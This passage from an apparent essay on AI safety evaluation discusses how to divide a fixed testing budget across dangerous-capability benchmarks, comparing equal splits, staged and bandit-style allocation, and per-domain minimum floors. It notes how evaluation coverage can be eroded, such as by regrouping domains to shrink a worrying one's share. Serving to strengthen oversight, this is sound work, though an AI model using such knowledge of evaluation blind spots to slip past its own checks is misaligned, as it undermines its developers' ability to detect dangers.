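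This is good support for an equal split when a planner cannot tell the options apart, but it assumes the options are independent. If the ten subdomains were always broken together or not at all, both methods would have a 1% chance. Tests of the same ability are close to that case, so Gutjahr's result favours equal shares for groups of tests whose results are independent of each other, and there may be far fewer such groups than benchmarks on the list.

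The comparison with software testing is limited because these studies count a search as successful once it finds any failure. A software tester can fix that fault and start again, but a planner who finds a dangerous cyber capability still needs to know before release whether the model has dangerous biology capabilities. The chance of finding at least one danger is therefore too low a standard for dividing the budget.

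### Better ways to draw up the list

Splitting by domain first is the simplest remedy, and it stops a prolific benchmark builder from taking over the budget. But the allocation then depends heavily on where the domain boundaries are drawn, and labelling groups can itself distort decisions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Medical Resources Allocated Equally Across Groups, but More Efficiently Across Individuals* describes experiments in which people allocated medical resources among 12 patients less efficiently when a line and two labels divided the patients into groups of six. Participants seem to have tried to be fair to the groups, even though the groups didn't matter.

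Fairness to domains doesn't matter either. A boundary between domains is easier to defend if results on either side would lead to different safeguards. Filters on questions about viruses do nothing against network attacks, so biology and cyber should be separate. Finding software flaws and breaking into networks may call for much the same safeguards. If so, they belong in one domain, even if different teams test them. Chemical weapons are harder to place. Budgeting for them together with biology is reasonable only if the combined domain keeps some tests of each.

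Within a domain, the planner can merge near-duplicates. Suppose the cyber domain has 500 runs and 12 benchmarks, eight of which are collections of similar short exercises. An equal split by benchmark gives those eight about 333 runs. If the planner counts them as one group, that group and the other four benchmarks get 100 runs each. Spreading the group's 100 runs over all eight benchmarks would leave about a dozen for each, so it would usually be better to run only one or two of them, with enough runs for each.

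When deciding which tests to merge, the planner should consider what the tests require a model to do as well as past correlations between their scores, which are unreliable when they come from only a few models. The planner can also keep both tests after merging them. If a model does well on a public benchmark but badly on a private near-duplicate, it may have seen the public questions in training. Running the second test occasionally costs little and helps check for that.

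Both remedies leave the planner with choices that can change the budget, so it helps to fix the list and the grouping before any results come in. Otherwise a team that fears an awkward finding could split a safe domain into several, which would reduce the worrying domain's share without anyone openly cutting it. New models sometimes require new tests, so the rule should also cover the reasons for grouping. The planner can then add a new test to an existing domain without automatically increasing that domain's share.

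A planner can also calculate the split under several reasonable lists. In the example, the share for cyber ranges from 17% to 40%. If no run succeeded, the upper bound on the average success rate would be 0.6% with the smaller share and 0.25% with the larger. If the developer would make the same decision about safeguards with either bound, the planner can choose the smaller share and give the 700-run difference to domains with weaker evidence.

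## Can a planner do better by moving money as results come in?

So far the planner has divided the whole budget before the first run. It can instead test in stages, giving every benchmark a small first round and then using the results to spend the rest where more evidence could still change a decision. Developers already do some of this. For example, OpenAI scaled up its testing of Astra's safeguards after a few days of alarming cyber results.

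The planner's next step should depend on how each benchmark went. If the model has already done the dangerous task, more runs only show how often it succeeds, so the planner can stop or move on to a harder test. If the model failed but got most of the way, more runs are clearly worth buying. The choice is harder when every attempt failed early, because after a few runs a rare ability looks the same as no ability.

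### Thirty benchmarks in two rounds

If the planner with 3,000 runs splits them equally across 30 benchmarks, each benchmark gets 100 runs. The planner then has a 63% chance of finding a dangerous ability that shows in 1% of runs on one benchmark.

In a staged plan, all 30 benchmarks first get 20 runs each, using 600 runs, and ten of them then get 240 more each. If the planner picks the right benchmark for the second round, it gets 260 runs in total and the chance of finding the ability is 93%. If the planner leaves it out, the chance is 18%. The staged plan therefore does at least as well as the equal split only if the ten benchmarks include the right one at least 61% of the time. Ten benchmarks picked at random would include it 33% of the time, and the overall chance of finding the ability would be 43%, much worse than with an equal split.

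The first round gives less help with this choice than one might expect. If the ability shows in the first 20 runs, the planner has already found it. The second round matters only when all 20 runs failed, and by then the benchmark looks just like any other on which the model failed 20 times. If q is the chance of picking it in that situation, the overall chance of finding the ability is

0.18 + 0.82 × 0.91 × q,

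where 0.91 is the chance that 240 more runs reveal it. So the planner needs some evidence besides successes and failures to get q up to 61%. The model may have completed 15 of the 20 steps in an attack, or an expert reading the logs may see that it failed because of a broken tool.

The answer also depends on how rare the ability is.

| Share of runs that show the ability | Found by equal split | Found by two rounds, if picked | Found by two rounds, if not picked | How often the planner must pick it to break even |
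|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | 64% | 98% |
| 1% | 63% | 93% | 18% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 23% | 2% | 36% |

Staging works poorly for an ability that appears in 5% of runs, because the ability has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs but almost always appears at least once in 100. If an ability appears in one run out of 1,000, the planner needs to do only slightly better than chance for staging to help, but will probably miss the ability under either plan.

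With a larger first round, a bad choice reduces the chance of detection by less. If every benchmark gets 50 runs and ten of them get 150 more, the chance of finding the 1% ability is 87% if the right benchmark is among the ten and 39% if it isn't. The planner has to include the right benchmark 51% of the time to do as well as an equal split.

A planner can move runs without guessing by taking them from benchmarks where the model has already succeeded. Suppose the model succeeds on ten of the 30 benchmarks within the first 20 runs on each. The planner can stop testing those ten and share their 800 unused runs among the other 20, which then get 140 runs each. This raises the chance of finding a 1% ability on each of them from 63% to 76%. But the planner learns little about how often the model succeeds on the first ten, and a rate measured by stopping at the first success tends to be too high.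 Those ten need more runs if the decision depends on what a break-in would cost an attacker.

### Contests and exams

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and uses the result of each try to decide which machine to try next. In the versions relevant here, the player wants to answer a question about the machines and does not care about the winnings.

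Researchers have most often studied how to find the option with the highest average. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, call this kind of problem a contest. They compare it with an exam, where the player has to sort every option as above or below a threshold, and any number can pass.

An evaluation planner usually needs to know whether a model crosses the threshold for safeguards in each domain. Knowing that cyberattack is the model's most dangerous domain doesn't tell the developer whether to add safeguards there, or whether biology needs them too. Each domain has its own threshold, which Locatelli and colleagues' method can handle at no extra cost. Within a domain, the planner often has the easier task of finding out whether the model passes any of several tests that would all lead to the same safeguards.

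Equal sampling looks strongest when there are only two options. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023), in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, proved that when each trial is a success or a failure, any method that beats equal sampling on one problem does worse than it on another. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) likewise finds equal sampling optimal or close to it for two options, unless one gives noisier results than the other.

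The case for equal sampling in a contest is weaker when there are more options. Wang and colleagues show that on some problems it still beats Successive Rejects, a well-known method that drops the worst-looking option after each round. But *Box Thirding* (2026) notes that a method that favours promising options makes considerably fewer mistakes in practice. In an example from *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), equal sampling needs a budget that grows with the square of the number of options. The budget for successive halving, which drops the worse half after each round, grows only slightly faster than the number of options. By the example's formulas, equal sampling needs 25 times the budget of successive halving with 1,000 options, but only one and a half times with 30.

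*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) shows that with three or more options, every adaptive method does worse on some problem than the best fixed split someone could choose if they knew the answers in advance. With 30 options, there is always a problem on which the method's chance of error shrinks at no more than about 70% of the rate that split achieves as the budget grows. So a planner should not expect early results to lead to the best split.

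### How adaptive sampling works in an exam

In an exam, options closer to the threshold need more samples. Locatelli and colleagues show that, if all results are equally noisy, a near-optimal plan samples each option in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is its distance from the threshold. Halving that distance quadruples the samples needed.

Suppose one test result is five points from its threshold and 29 others are 20 points from theirs. The close result should get 16 times as many runs as each of the others, or about 36% of the budget. An equal split gives it 3%, so the planner would need a budget about 11 times larger to measure it just as precisely. If all 30 results were equally far from their thresholds, an equal split would be best.

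The planner doesn't know these distances in advance. Locatelli and colleagues' method estimates them along the way. It samples every option once, and after that always samples the option with the smallest value of

√T × (estimated distance from the threshold),

where T is the number of samples the option has had. This is the option whose side of the threshold is least clear so far. The method needs no tuning, and the planner can stop it at any time. They prove that, given enough samples, its chance of error falls as fast as any method can achieve, apart from a constant factor. In their simulations with ten options and 500 samples, only methods that knew in advance how hard the problem was could do better.

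In the 30-benchmark example, suppose the threshold is a 1% success rate on every benchmark. While the model fails every run, every estimated rate is zero and equally far from the threshold, so the method samples the benchmarks in turn, which splits the budget equally. If the model then succeeds once in its first 20 runs on one benchmark, its estimated rate there is 5%, four percentage points from the threshold, while the others are still one point away. The method will not return to that benchmark until the others have had 320 runs each, which is more than the budget allows. It therefore takes runs from benchmarks where the model has succeeded and shares them equally among the rest, which is the one move that needed no guess.

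### Is anything over the threshold?

A planner who only wants to know whether a model reaches the danger threshold on any test needs far fewer samples to answer yes than no, because one confirmed dangerous result is enough for a yes, while a no requires checking every test. If 30 tests are equally far from the threshold, a confident no takes about 30 times as many samples as a confident yes, according to the limits that Jourdan and Réda (2023) give for very high confidence in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*. In *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, Li and Cheung (2026) give a method that needs close to the fewest possible samples for either answer. They point out that ranking the tests wastes samples, because the planner does not need to know their order.

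Jourdan and Réda compare equal sampling with their own adaptive method. Equal sampling achieves the best rate that any method could guarantee across all problems when some option is over the threshold, but the adaptive method has the better guarantee when none is. The latter case matters for safety because evaluators spend much of their effort trying to rule dangers out.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The adaptive method's guarantee includes a large constant, so it is better than the guarantee for equal sampling only when the options differ widely in their distance from the threshold. With one result five points away and 29 results 20 points away, the adaptive method's guarantee is better by about a sixth. The method did better in experiments than its guarantee suggests. One experiment used data on 18 ways of giving stem cells to premature infants with brain damage, and the adaptive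 method was better at finding a treatment that worked than methods based on equal sampling.

A planner should not use this method across domains, though. As soon as one option looks good, the method concentrates testing on confirming it, at the expense of the others. This is sensible for someone who needs one good treatment, but a planner who used it on a whole evaluation could spend the budget on proving that a model is dangerous in cyber and learn almost nothing about biology.

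### Other AI tasks with a fixed number of runs

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) is the closest test of these ideas on AI evaluation. It used 824 recorded trials in which an AI agent handled airline customers' requests in 70 scenarios. Each scenario had an impact score from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an action the agent could not undo. The method draws a plausible failure rate for each scenario given the results so far, multiplies it by the impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. It also predicts failure rates for untried scenarios from features such as whether they involve a payment.

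With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that someone with perfect knowledge could have found, while an equal split found 25%. A third of the equal split's trials went to scenarios where the agent never failed. The gap narrowed as the budget grew, and at 700 trials the equal split reached 81%. The predictions from scenario features helped only with 100 trials or fewer, when there were few results to learn from.

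This is a large gain, but it depends on counting every failure, including repeats in the same scenario. The equal split tried each scenario at most once in 50 trials, so its 22 or so failures were all in different scenarios. The adaptive method found about 44, but an unknown number of these were repeats. A planner looking for dangers gains most from the first success on a benchmark and much less from the fifth. Failures were also common in this experiment, at more than four in ten of the equal split's trials, so the adaptive method soon had results to guide its choices. With an ability that appears in 1% of runs, most of its trials would find nothing. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined, and that nobody should treat it as verified safe.

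Researchers have also moved attempts between questions to get more correct answers from a model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, Nguyen (2026) asks a model each question twice, stops if the two answers agree, and uses the remaining attempts on questions where they differ. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points over an equal split, across five models and five benchmarks.

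The same rule would be dangerous if a planner applied it to passes and failures. A model that shows an ability in 1% of runs fails twice in a row 98% of the time, and the rule would then stop testing it. By Nguyen's formula, an ability that shows in a fraction p of runs has a p(1 − p)^m chance of first appearing in the run right after the first m. After 20 runs, this chance is highest for abilities that show about 5% of the time, and 18 times lower for an ability that shows 0.1% of the time. A planner who wants to find as many abilities as possible would therefore also neglect the rarest, even if one of them could do the most harm.

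Some studies aim to measure an average score precisely. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) matched the accuracy of equal sampling with 15% to 28% fewer expert labels by concentrating on the most variable questions. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) starts with a small pilot, split equally across tasks, to estimate how variable each task is, and notes that the pilot uses part of the same budget. That goal does not suit the search for a rare danger, because a benchmark with 20 failures out of 20 appears not to vary at all.

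When nothing has succeeded yet, a planner needs another signal. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, found that a single response is a poor guide to what a model can do. On questions a model had just answered wrongly, its true success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained simple predictors to estimate that rate from the model's internal activity, and using them to divide a budget of attempts worked better than splitting it equally. Such a predictor might help a planner choose benchmarks for a second round, but it has to be trained on examples of success, and a new danger has none.

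### Why the spread of difficulty matters

When tests are equally hard, moving runs between them gains nothing because of diminishing returns. If two abilities each show in 0.5% of runs, the best way to use 200 runs is to give each test 100. If one of the abilities instead shows in 10% of runs, the planner can move 60 runs from the easy test to the hard one. This lowers the chance of finding the common ability from almost 100% to 98.5% but raises the chance of finding the rare one from 39% to 55%.

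Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, measured this effect on the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of points. Three AI systems each proposed many routes per map and kept the best. On maps like those in their training, even the best possible reallocation of attempts cut the routes' excess length by only 0.7% to 2.5%. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar maps, it cut the excess by 13.3% for one system, 11.8% for another, and only 0.5% for the third, which handled the unfamiliar maps well. Across many mixtures, the spread of difficulty predicted the gain, but the average difficulty did not predict it consistently.

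This suggests that a planner with a mix of easy and very hard tests has more to gain from staging than one whose tests are all hard. The planner also has to tell the easy tests from the hard ones. Bae's best rule gave each map 20 attempts, fitted a curve to the results and used the curve to divide the remaining attempts. It achieved 88% to 93% of the possible gain for the two systems that struggled, but did 1.35% worse than an equal split for the third, because it divided attempts according to differences that were due to chance. Successive halving did worse than this rule for all three systems, because it spent most of the budget on 30 to 60 of the 240 maps.

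Bae also compared reallocation with improving the routes themselves. For one system, reallocating attempts cut the average excess length from 28% to 24%. A standard clean-up step that takes about three milliseconds per route cut it to 2.5%, and after that step reallocation no longer helped. Similarly, evaluators whose elicitation is poor may gain more from improving it than from reallocating runs. For example, it took better tools to reveal GPT-4 Turbo's skill at exploiting buffer overflows, and no reallocation of runs would have revealed it.

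### Tests that can no longer change the decision

A test loses most of its value for a release once the developer has decided to add the relevant safeguards whatever the result. This happened in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of stricter protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but it could not rule out the need because Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on important tests. It therefore applied them as a precaution.

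After that decision, more runs to test whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections could not have made the release safer. At most, they could have shown that the protections were unnecessary, which is useful if the developer would then remove them and spare legitimate users the inconvenience.

Other tests in the same domain are still useful. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 also describes testing for ASL-4, the next level up, in which outside experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Safeguards need testing too. SecureBio found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals about DNA screening by testing the model's safeguards. Results can also serve as a baseline for later models.

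A developer that decides early to add safeguards in one domain can free part of that domain's evaluation budget. Suppose 12 of the 30 benchmarks cover cyberattack, and after the first 20 runs on each, the developer decides to add cyber safeguards whatever further runs show. An equal split would have given those 12 benchmarks another 960 runs in total. If the planner shares these among the other 18 benchmarks, each gets about 153 runs instead of 100, and the chance of finding an ability that appears in 1% of runs rises from 63% to 79%. But some of the freed money may be better spent on attacking the new safeguards, which there was no reason to test before the decision.

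This reasoning applies only if the safeguards would work against the danger in question. Filters on a company's own service do nothing once someone has stolen the model or the developer has published it, so a developer who plans to publish still needs to know what the model can do without the filters.

### Experts are harder to move than runs

Most bandit methods choose where to spend next after every result, which is impractical when a result takes days. At GPT-6 Astra's median solution time, two rounds on the Zero Energy range would take about three and a half days, even if the planner ran all the tests in each round in parallel and read the results instantly. Testers may have less than three weeks, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a planner can probably fit in only two or three rounds before a release.

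A planner can move compute from biology to cyber evaluations in minutes, but cannot reassign a virologist to attack a web browser. Specialists have to be booked weeks ahead, and by the time the first results arrive, cancelling them saves little money. The planner also cannot adjust an eight-week trial with human novices in response to what happens in the week before release.

Staging also takes expert time. The planner in the two-round example needs to pick the right benchmark 61% of the time, and most of the evidence for that choice is in the logs of failed runs. At ten minutes per log, an expert would need 100 hours to read the logs of all 600 first-round runs. Reading only two logs from each benchmark would take ten hours, but the expert could easily miss the one attempt that nearly worked.

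The planner can prepare for this by separating the people who can move between domains from those who cannot. Engineers who build tools for agents are useful in several domains, so it makes sense to leave part of their time unassigned until the first results are in. For specialists, the planner could pay for a few days on call in each domain, so that they can follow up a surprising result, though some of those days will go unused.

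### A floor for each domain

A floor is a minimum amount of testing that a domain gets whatever the early results show. The bandit studies give a statistical reason to have one. Jourdan and Réda found that their method sometimes took extremely long to reach an answer, and that forcing it to keep sampling every option solved the problem. In Bae's experiments, successive halving worked best when every map first got 20 attempts, and worse with no minimum.

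Incentives are another reason to guarantee each domain a minimum budget. An adaptive rule spends less where tests find nothing. Poor tests tend to find nothing, so a domain that relies on them loses money first, and the lack of findings then looks like evidence of safety. Commercial pressure also encourages cuts. Shortly before a release, the cost of a delay is clear, while the benefit of another week of biology tests is uncertain, and someone who wants to cut those tests can truthfully say that the results so far look fine. A series of cuts that each seem small and reasonable could leave a domain with almost no testing. This argument does not rest on a documented case, but a minimum budget costs little if the worry is unfounded.

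Suppose a planner with 3,000 runs and six domains guarantees each domain 300 runs and keeps 1,200 in reserve. If every run fails, the 95% upper bound on the average success rate is 1% for a domain that gets only its 300 runs, compared with 0.6% under an equal split. Giving the whole reserve to one domain brings it to 1,500 runs and lowers its bound to 0.2%, but leaves the other five at 1%.

The floor will hold under pressure only if the developer sets it before any results come in. Early results should change only how the reserve is spent. Spending less than the floor should require agreement from someone who is not responsible for the launch date. If the developer has already decided to add safeguards in a domain such as biology, the floor can pay for testing those safeguards or the next threshold up, so that the precaution is not used to justify taking money out of that domain.

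The unit used to set a floor also matters. A team could meet a floor of 300 runs with attempts that stop after a few thousand tokens, so the rule has to specify a token limit high enough that a failure is evidence that the model can't do the task. A floor in dollars buys less testing if the next model costs more to run. Each floor should apply to a whole domain, so that teams can't increase their guaranteed share by adding benchmarks. If the developer publishes the floors in advance and later reports what each domain received, outsiders can check whether it kept to them.
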